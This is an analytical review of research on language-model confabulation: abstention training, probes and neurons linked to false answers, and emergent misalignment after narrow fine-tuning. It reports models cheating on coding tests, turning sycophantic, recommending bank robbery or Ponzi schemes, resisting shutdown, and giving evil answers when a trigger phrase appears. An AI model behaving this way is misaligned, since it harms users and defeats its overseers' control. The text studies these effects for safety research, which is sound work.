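The effect of model size in R-Tuning may come partly from its labels. OpenLLaMA 3B got 21% of test questions right on the MMLU training subjects, no better than guessing among four options, so most of its "certain" labels must have marked lucky guesses. No internal signal could have predicted which questions those were. The model learned to refuse almost everything and answered only 6% of questions on the trained subjects and 2% on the held-out ones. A larger model knows more of the answers, so its labels are more accurate and it can learn more from them.

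Size alone doesn't make models abstain reliably, however. Liang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters and no special training. As size increased, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9% to 47% to 57% on the researchers' eight-domain test, but fell from 82% to 71% to 63% on SelfAware.

Training a model to say "I don't know" on several datasets should help the behavior carry over to new domains. A model trained on one dataset can reduce its loss with any cue that works there, including a quirk of the wording. If the datasets have different quirks, a cue that works in all of them becomes more useful, and a signal of whether the model knows the answer is one of the few cues that could do so.

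Zhang and colleagues trained models on five datasets at once and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 points of average precision, from the smallest model to the largest. These are small gains on a fairly similar task. One HaluEval question asks which of two tennis players won more Grand Slam titles, and one in HotpotQA, a training dataset, asks which of two magazines started first. Zhang and colleagues didn't use HaluEval to test models trained on a single dataset, so we can't tell from this result whether mixing tasks helped.

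Training on a mixture of tasks can also fail to help on those same tasks. In the same experiment, R-Tuning scored 54 on MMLU with the 7-billion-parameter model, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 64. Liang and colleagues' model trained only on mathematics discriminated better across eight domains than the one fine-tuned on 12 datasets. Those two models differed in training method as well as data, so a fair test would apply one method to a single subject and to a mixture of the same size, then compare the two resulting models on subjects that neither was trained on.

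## Do confabulations share one mechanism inside the model?

Training on mathematics changed how often models declined factual questions. A single internal mechanism that controls whether a model answers, whatever the subject, would easily explain this. Weakening it in one subject would weaken it in the others, as we would expect if confabulation were a general disposition. Separate mechanisms for medicine, law and airports would suggest that confabulation is task-local, though training could still shift several of them in the same direction.

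Researchers look for the mechanisms behind confabulation in a model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes text. They often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether an answer is false.

### A signal can predict fabrication without causing it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the error, but not that the model uses this information. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained on one model can also detect invented names and other details in text that a different model wrote. *Grounding Probes* (2026) likewise detects unsupported statements from the activations of a separate "observer" model that only reads the text. Nothing inside the observer can have caused the fabrication, so its probe may simply detect that a claim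 is implausible given what the observer learned in training.

To test whether a signal causes confabulation, researchers have to change it while the model is running and see whether the model fabricates more or less. They also need to make an equally large change to a random part of the model, because any strong disturbance can alter answers. The cause is general only if the same change affects fabrication in several domains.

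### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for a signal that separates names a model knows from names it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at any moment. For each component j and type of name t, they calculated

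$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t},$$

where the two f's are the shares of unknown and known names on which the component is active. They chose the component whose lowest score across the four types was highest, which ruled out any that responded only to unknown songs, for example. The winner was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The reverse calculation gave a component for known names. The most general components were in the middle layers, while those in earlier layers were more specialized and less accurate.

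Strengthening the unknown-name component made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, whatever their type. It could also make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name component reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model invented details about a player it otherwise declined to discuss. When the researchers altered the model so that no part of it could produce the unknown-name signal, refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the first result because it suggests the model normally relies on the signal when it refuses.

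The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was also about twice as large as the activations it changed, so the model was running under unusual conditions.

Ferrando and colleagues found these components in a model that had only been pre-trained, yet they affected refusals in the version fine-tuned for conversation. Pre-training apparently produces a signal for familiar names, and fine-tuning then connects it to refusal, which fits the intermediate view. The unknown-name component also reduced attention to the name, the same change that Dang and colleagues proposed as the cause of errors after training on unfamiliar facts.

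A model can recognize a name and still answer wrongly. Ferrando and colleagues separately searched for components whose activity differed between right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases such as "reasons unknown" and on reports that someone's condition "was not disclosed".

### Declining by default

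Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar arrangement, which suggests how the signal and the refusal are connected. Components that promote a refusal become active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model declines by default. Components that respond to familiar people and topics suppress these refusal components. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates the components for familiar people, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

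The name Michael Batkin is unfamiliar to Haiku, so the default refusal stays in place and the model replies that it can't find a sports figure of that name. When researchers artificially activated the components for known answers, the model instead named a seemingly random sport. Without the conversation format, it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". The default refusal seems to come from fine-tuning.

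Fabrication can occur when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the components for known names were weakly active, which kept the model from refusing. When the researchers suppressed those components strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

In this account, confabulation has both a general and a local part. The default refusal acts as a cutoff shared by all subjects, so training that weakened it should increase fabrication in all of them. The misfires vary by subject, depending on which names the training data made familiar. A model could therefore invent many legal cases and few drug interactions even if the same mechanism controlled both.

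The account is incomplete, though. Activating the components for unknown names did not make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so other parts of the model probably contribute to the decision to answer or refuse.

### From celebrities to court procedures

Ferrando and colleagues asked about players, films, cities and songs, all popular subjects, using a fixed question template for each. Ardoin and colleagues tested a wider range by writing 1,510 questions in eight categories, about half on real things and half on things they had invented, such as the "Immediate Adjudication Priority Statute". They recorded the activations of Llama 3 8B just before it began each answer.

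For each category, the researchers reduced the activations to two dimensions, trained a classifier to separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, and tested it on the other categories. They also trained a classifier on seven categories and tested it on the eighth.

| Category | Trained on it, tested on the others | Trained on the others, tested on it |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 95.8% | 100% |
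| Culture | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Proteins | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Law | 90.0% | 92.7% |
| English words | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| French words | 83.6% | 97.0% |
| Airports | 74.3% | 94.5% |
| Medicine | 51.2% | 92.5% |

The last column suggests that medicine does not have a separate mechanism, despite its low figure. A classifier that had never seen a medical question got 92.5% of them right, while the one trained on medicine got only 75% right on its own category. The low figure may come from the reduction to two dimensions, which keeps the largest differences between questions. Among the varied medical questions, those differences may have had little to do with whether the thing asked about existed. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier trained on medical questions got 92% right in the other categories.

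The model seems to produce the signal when a question requires knowledge about the thing named, rather than whenever it sees an unfamiliar name. Classifiers trained on questions about what letter a name ended in, or whether it rhymed with another word, were close to chance on the ordinary questions.

The results were weaker for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention layers. Only the classifier trained on proteins transferred well. Without the reduction to two dimensions, average accuracy on other categories ranged from 61% to 89%, depending on the training category.

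All these classifiers separate real things from invented ones, not fabrications from refusals. To test the effect on behavior, Ardoin and colleagues took the direction that separated real from invented celebrities in the model's activations and shifted the activations along it on all eight kinds of question. Stronger shifts made the model invent fewer answers and admit ignorance more often. Moderate shifts mostly left its answers about real things intact, but extreme ones made it deny knowing real things too. Strong shifts could also make its text incoherent.

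A direction found with celebrities can therefore reduce fabrication about diseases and statutes, as we would expect if the mechanism were shared. But pushing a model into a state where it admits ignorance might work in every subject even if separate mechanisms normally produce that state. Ardoin and colleagues also caution that their single direction may combine several signals, such as one for unknown topics and another for creative writing.

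### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a shared mechanism in individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward layers. They had a model answer questions from TriviaQA ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the words in each response that stated the answer.

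For each neuron j, the researchers measured its share of the layer's output at those words:

$$\text{contribution}_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Here h is the layer's whole output and h<sup>(j)</sup> is the part that comes from neuron j. They then trained a classifier to pick out the answer words of false responses from all other words, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, called "H-Neurons", made up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model, and only about ten of the more than 450,000 in Llama 3.1 8B.

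The researchers tested the classifiers on new trivia questions, on biomedical questions from the BioASQ dataset, and on questions about invented things, such as the maker of a nonexistent medicine. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
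| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

In all six models, neurons chosen with trivia questions predicted biomedical errors better than random neurons did. In five of the six, the classifier did better on biomedicine than on NQ-Open, another set of general-knowledge questions, so the change of subject doesn't seem to explain the loss of accuracy.

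The results for invented things are less consistent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the H-Neurons did worse than random ones and scored below 50%, the chance level on a balanced test. The high scores in other models may be partly due to an easier task. The only sound reply to a question about a nonexistent medicine is a refusal or correction, so a classifier could do well by telling refusals from answers. Even random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B.

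Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and gave the models four tests:

- **False premises:** questions that assume something untrue, such as that cats have feathers.
- **Misleading text:** questions to answer from a passage with false information.
- **Sycophancy:** whether a model abandons a right answer when the user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
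- **Harmful requests:** 390 forbidden questions, each with a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training.

Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant on all four tests, and suppressing them made the models less compliant. On average, compliance rose by about 3 percentage points per unit increase in the scaling factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. As the scaling factor increased, Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubtful users more often at first, then less often.

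Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. If so, confabulation would be one result of a disposition that also produces flattery and dangerous advice. But the experiment supports this only weakly. The researchers report no comparison with random neurons for these four tests, so some of the change may come from disturbing the model. A user may also want an answer based on the supplied passage, even when the passage is wrong. The tests don't directly measure how often the models invent facts about obscure subjects, though the false-premise questions come close.

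The way they chose the neurons gives another reason for doubt. The models had answered all the training questions, so the classifier learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones rather than answering from declining. The neurons may therefore track a lack of knowledge more closely than a willingness to answer. The same classifiers also predicted errors in the pre-trained versions of the models, before fine-tuning had taught the models to decline. A signal of missing knowledge would again fit the intermediate view.

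### Different neurons, a similar signal

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection separately on trivia, biomedical and NQ-Open questions, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The table shows each classifier's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones in Gemma 3 4B.

| Trained on | Tested on trivia | Tested on biomedicine | Tested on NQ-Open |
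|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Biomedicine | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Every classifier did better than chance on every dataset, but no neuron was in all three selections. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, and the trivia and NQ-Open selections shared one. The biomedical and NQ-Open selections shared none, even though the NQ-Open classifier ranked biomedical answers well.

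The selection method can explain much of this. Neurons that rise and fall together carry much the same information, so a penalty that favors few neurons tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data determine which one it keeps. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier left out.

The selections varied even within a dataset. Cavus and colleagues reran the method on random resamples of each dataset and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.69 within a dataset, compared with 0.29 between trivia and biomedicine. Changing the subject thus makes the selections differ more, but with only 4 to 10 neurons in each, it is hard to say by how much.

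Fabrications in two subjects can have something in common and still look different inside the model. Suppose that wrong answers shift the activations by s + u<sub>A</sub> in subject A and by s + u<sub>B</sub> in subject B. The part s is shared, and the two u's are specific to their subjects. If all three are perpendicular, the u's have equal length u, and random variation is the same in every direction, then a detector trained in A keeps this fraction of its sensitivity in B:

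$$\frac{d'_{A \to B}}{d'_{A \to A}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + u^2}.$$

If the shared and specific parts are equally strong, a detector with a d′ of 2 in its own subject has a d′ of 1 in the other subject, and its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.76. It would still be useful there, but a detector trained in that other subject would do better and might use quite different neurons.

Typical activity also differs between topics, so a cutoff set on one can fail on another even when the classifier still ranks answers well. The NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 on biomedical questions, but with its original cutoff, its accuracy averaged equally over right and wrong answers was only 54%.

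Whether the neurons cause fabrication is less clear. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons, the share of trivia questions that Gemma answered correctly fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the 2.4-point drop may have come from switching off neurons of any kind. The researchers conclude that the selected neurons have a larger effect than random ones, but their significance test compares the altered model only with the unaltered one.

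Lower accuracy is also odd if the neurons produce fabrications, since switching them off should leave fewer false answers. But the scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have declined more often, invented more, or both. The classifiers' training data also counted questions the model always declined as hallucinations, so some of the transfer in the table could come from detecting refusals.

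### Changing the subject or changing the task

Other tests of whether detectors work outside their training data have had mixed results. *ICR Probe* (2025), a method that tracks how activations change from layer to layer, kept an AUROC of at least 0.66 on datasets it wasn't trained on. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that several detectors were close to chance on new data. Detectors for Llama 2 7B that were trained on one dataset and tested on another had overall AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55.

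They also found that a good score on a mixed dataset can be misleading. The dataset RAGTruth combines question answering, summaries and texts written from structured data. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86% of the texts written from data, but in only about half of the other responses. A rule that flagged every text written from data, without looking at the model's activations, had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading detector had 0.73 overall but between 0.40 and 0.64 within each task, so much of its success came from recognizing the task.

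This work mostly concerns statements that a supplied text doesn't support, which are often not confabulations. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested Gao and colleagues' approach more directly. They trained neuron classifiers in six domains on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier in every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the training domain and 0.563 in the other domains. By the formula above, very roughly a fifth of the signal would be shared.

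They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature, but the domains they tested differ in task as well as subject. The general questions come from TriviaQA, while the financial test asks for the sentiment of a sentence, the moral one asks for a judgment about behavior, and the code one asks whether a program has a security flaw. A model can fail the last three without lacking or inventing a fact. The experiment therefore shows that different kinds of error have different internal signs, which is compatible with a common mechanism for confabulation.

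The pattern of transfer supports this reading. Classifiers transferred best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, and both domains were tested with multiple-choice questions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two domains share a style of reasoning, but the shared format could also explain it. Some transfers were worse than chance. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so its ranking was largely reversed. That could happen if "yes" was usually the wrong answer in one test and the right answer in the other.

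The classifiers of Gao and colleagues and of Cavus and colleagues mostly transferred to new subjects in tests that kept to short factual questions. Steyvers and colleagues similarly found that stated confidence carried over more reliably to new subjects than to a new task. If there is a shared signal of missing knowledge, it may extend across many subjects but only to tasks in which the model has to recall a fact.

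Vaddi and Vaddi also tested whether the neurons they had selected caused errors. They switched these neurons off or amplified them up to threefold in three of the models. The error rate changed by less than one percentage point in every condition, including in the domain they had used for the selection.

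## How can narrow training change a model's character broadly?

Training a model on one subject could affect its confabulations about others by changing the character it presents, even if those confabulations share no mechanism specific to confabulation. Most of what researchers know about such changes comes from studies of emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow narrow fine-tuning.

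### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers were openly malicious.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using 44 of the original test questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. They also replaced the code with wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. After training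 on bad advice about cars, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the code experiment on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
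|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93 | 94 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89 | 84 | 54 |

These are average scores, so they don't show how many answers were malicious. Secure code barely affected the two GPT models, so the flaws, rather than fine-tuning on code in general, caused their decline. The Qwen results are harder to interpret because secure code lowered those scores too, and both fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 often gave incoherent answers.

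Another control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that a model trained on these examples does not become broadly misaligned. The code is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what supplying it implies about the character of whoever supplies it.

### Training as evidence about a character

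Marks and colleagues' explanation of this result starts with pre-training. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to represent what kind of person is speaking, so it learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training develops one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and the model answers users by predicting what the Assistant would say.

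On this account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant inserts security flaws that nobody asked for, it is less likely to be competent and well-meaning, and more likely to be careless, sarcastic or malicious. Bayes' rule puts the idea in a simple form:

$$P(\text{character}\mid\text{examples}) \propto P(\text{character})\prod_i P(\text{answer}_i\mid\text{question}_i,\text{character}).$$

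Suppose there are only three possible characters, with the invented probabilities below.

| Character | Probability at first | Chance of writing such code | After 2 examples | After 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and helpful | 99% | 1% | 12% | Nearly 0% |
| Careless | 0.9% | 20% | 44% | 4% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 60% | 44% | 96% |

The malicious character starts out as the rarest of the three, but it overtakes the others because each example is more probable coming from it. The model also becomes more likely to show that character's other traits, such as recommending crimes or expressing a wish for power. If the user asks for insecure code, all three characters would supply it about equally often, so training on those examples doesn't favor any of them.

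Real fine-tuning is much less decisive than this calculation. After thousands of examples, a model is still harmless much of the time, so training must be changing how likely each character is rather than selecting one.

In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model* on LessWrong, a reader objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result, a model that stayed harmless, because most people who write insecure code don't know any better. The reply was that the training examples don't look like ordinary mistakes. In one, the user is building a telehealth app, and the response processes patients' data with a Python function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. About a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file without being asked to.

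The reader replied that careless programmers do such things every day, and asked for predictions made in advance. That is fair, because a theory that explains results only after they are known is hard to test. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account covers.

### Looking for the character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into 2.1 million components. They then found the 1,000 components whose activity on the test questions rose most after training on wrong answers. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making too many answers incoherent.

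The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. This is good evidence that the harmful training strengthened a feature the model had already learned in pretraining.

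Reasoning models provide a more direct sign. When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a different character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

The change involves more than adopting one villainous character, though. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm or satire, and different training sets activated different combinations. Models trained on bad code tended to mention control or privacy violations, while models trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice. None of the trained models behaved quite like a model with any single feature strengthened.

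In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether character matters more than wrong content. They had GPT-5 answer questions from Wang and colleagues' sets on health, careers and cars as an openly evil assistant. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on either these answers or ordinary incorrect advice.

The evil answers made both models clearly misaligned on unrelated questions but left their MMLU scores almost unchanged. Incorrect advice lowered the MMLU scores and caused almost no misalignment. Training can therefore give a model a harmful character or reduce its general knowledge without doing the other.

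The near-zero effect of incorrect advice conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. Su and colleagues used much smaller models and a different judge, and either might explain the difference. Their main comparison is also less surprising than it sounds, because the evil answers displayed malice directly, while the bad advice only implied it. They found that activity along an "evil" direction rose and fell with evil behavior, but they didn't change that activity to test whether it caused the behavior. Wang and colleagues' steering experiments are stronger evidence of causation.

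### Why a broad change can be easier to learn

A model trained only on insecure code could learn that the Assistant is malicious, or that it is malicious when it writes code and helpful otherwise. The two rules fit the examples equally well, but the narrower one needs an extra condition that nothing in the training data rewards the model for learning.

The broad rule is also easier to learn because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model has already learned misaligned characters in pre-training. Strengthening one of them makes all the bad training answers more probable at once, which lowers the training loss. Their reinforcement learning results support this. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written answer, so if rewards can produce broad misalignment, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

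In a 2026 post on LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe the preference for broad changes as a Bayesian version of Occam's razor, the principle that favors simpler explanations. One character can explain many examples, whereas narrow exceptions have to explain them one at a time. Suppose the character has a prior probability of one in a million and gives each training answer a probability of one half. Each narrow exception has a prior probability of one in a hundred and predicts its own answer perfectly. After n examples, the two explanations have weights of

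$$10^{-6}\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^n \quad\text{and}\quad \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^n.$$

With three examples, the exceptions are still eight times as probable as the character, but with four, the character is about six times as probable. A model that updated this way would seem unaffected by the first few examples and then change abruptly.

Soligo and colleagues, cited in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), also argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment.

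If narrow training changes models broadly partly because the data lacks contrast, adding examples of good behavior outside the narrow case should help a model learn the narrower rule. Su and colleagues tested this by training models on 500 evil answers to questions that began with a trigger phrase and 500 normal answers to questions without it. The models gave evil answers when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal when it wasn't. A thousand examples were enough to teach the condition, so narrow training doesn't always cause broad change.

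### Harmless facts that change who is speaking

Harmless data can produce the same kind of generalization. Marks and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds, which then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it said that the United States had 38 states. The old names suggest when the speaker lived, without implying malice or error. This fits the account of training as evidence about a character.

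Berczi and colleagues showed that facts in a prompt can have a similar effect without fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B individually harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, on topics such as his birthplace and favorite music. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. The change was abrupt, as the Occam argument predicts. The model's alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 on five unrelated questions, and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

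The effect did not appear with every dataset. Earlier researchers had changed models' behavior by fine-tuning on the names of German cities, Israeli dishes and birds. When Berczi and colleagues put up to 90 of these examples in a prompt, they found essentially no change in persona. They suggest that a prompt works only when the facts point to a coherent character who is prominent in the pre-training data. That may be right, but fine-tuning on bird names produced a 19th-century speaker, so the model must already have had that character available. Fine-tuning and prompting may therefore differ more than their shared theory implies.

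Fine-tuning can change a model's character even when the training data don't show the Assistant speaking. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on third-person stories about people can take on those people's traits. Such stories give no direct evidence about which character the Assistant is, so a resemblance between the Assistant and a character may be enough for the traits to transfer.

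In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 datasets like these. The datasets read like ordinary training data, but each made a small model more likely to show one of eight unrelated behaviors, including resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the 19th century. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets predicted the side effects correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for a leading language model.

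The search favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary data have such effects. But it shows that people can't yet reliably predict the effects of training on an example by asking what sort of person would write it.

### Are the characters breaking down?

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning both favors a darker character and damages the model's ability to represent different characters and keep them apart. They call this damage persona-model collapse.

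They asked each model to play 100 characters, one of them a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times. Let μ<sub>pq</sub> be character p's average answer to question q, and σ<sub>pq</sub> the standard deviation of the ten answers. The two main measures are

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\mathrm{SD}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \left(\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}\right)^{-1}.$$

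Susceptibility, S, is how much the characters' average answers differ from each other. Robustness, R, is how consistently each character repeats its own answers.

After the four models were trained on insecure code, S rose by an average of 70% and R fell by 75%. The answers also became more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. None of the four models showed a clear loss of accuracy on MMLU, so a general decline in ability doesn't seem to explain these changes.

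The rise in S seems to conflict with a theory of collapse, because a higher S means that the characters' average answers lie further apart, and characters that had merged would give similar answers. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to a loss of nuance. If two characters who used to answer 2 and 3 now answer 0 and 5, the gap between them has grown, but the model no longer distinguishes mild disagreement from strong.

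The fall in R is easier to interpret but less specific. Training on secure code lowered R by 60%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss.

More direct evidence comes from Qwen3's activations. Costa and Vicente measured the effective number of independent directions along which 1,000 characters differed. In the final layer, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced this number by 10.5%, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the effects of insecure and secure code differed by only half a percentage point.

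Costa and Vicente's best argument against a simple change of character is that the misaligned models don't behave like any of the toxic characters tested. Most of the models trained on insecure code, when they weren't playing a role, gave high ratings to every kind of moral concern, including care and fairness. The original models gave care and fairness low ratings when told to play toxic characters.

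This is evidence that collapse accompanies emergent misalignment, but it does not yet show that collapse causes it. Costa and Vicente suggest testing this by adding a training penalty that preserves the characters' original answers and seeing whether the model still becomes misaligned.

### When narrow training stays narrow

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization that weakens with distance from the training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the original model's activations on each test question were from its average activations on the training questions. After fine-tuning, the models gave fewer evil answers to more distant questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20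 questions and reported the best-performing layer.

The format of the training data also matters, as wording did in Dang and colleagues' experiments. Misalignment fell by about half on average when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models have not acquired a general evil persona. As evidence, they note that distance didn't predict evil answers when they instructed the original models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them. The correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models. It was −0.66 in OLMo 3.1, almost the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma 3. The results are evidence against a character that appears equally everywhere, but they are compatible with one that appears more readily in familiar settings.

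Developers may be able to limit the spread by changing only part of a model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and tested them on other subjects. For each pair of subjects, results from different models and training settings fell close to one line:

$$z(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, z(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

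Here p is the share of unsafe answers, and z is the same function as in signal detection theory. The slope β measures how strongly changes in the trained subject carry over to the new one. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line, so it limited the spread mainly by teaching them less.

The slope of the line from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37 when the researchers trained only the last three layers, compared with 0.63 for the first three. Suppose that 10% of a model's do-it-yourself answers are unsafe when half of its medical answers are. If further training raises the medical figure to 90%, the do-it-yourself figure rises to about 21% with the shallower slope and 32% with the steeper one. Sycophancy, however, spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

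The setting in which a model learns a behavior matters too. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, describe a case at OpenAI in which rewards for creature metaphors, given while a chatbot was playing a nerdy character, led it to mention goblins in other roles. To study such leaks, they trained 120 models on four behaviors under 15 different system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. They defined narrowness as

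$$\Delta = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other prompts}},$$

where B is how strongly the model shows the behavior. The more a prompt moved the model's activations away from its default character before training, the narrower the result, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports a causal link. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did by default, then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. The cheating spread fully to other prompts, but only partly when they skipped the first step. In reinforcement learning, penalizing departures from a reference character cut such cheating from 42–55% of answers to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model still became more accurate.

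A small share of bad examples may also have no visible effect. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers in a training set were wrong, but with insecure code, misalignment appeared only when it made up 75% of the examples. The toxic persona feature was already more active with 5% bad examples, when they still detected no misalignment in their tests, so a model that passes such tests may have changed internally.

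Retraining also reversed the broad change quickly. Thirty-five training steps on correct health advice reduced the insecure-code model's misaligned answers to 0.5%. This largely restored the model's general character, but even with further training, it remained more likely to write insecure code than a copy retrained on secure code.

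## Does confabulation behave like a character trait?

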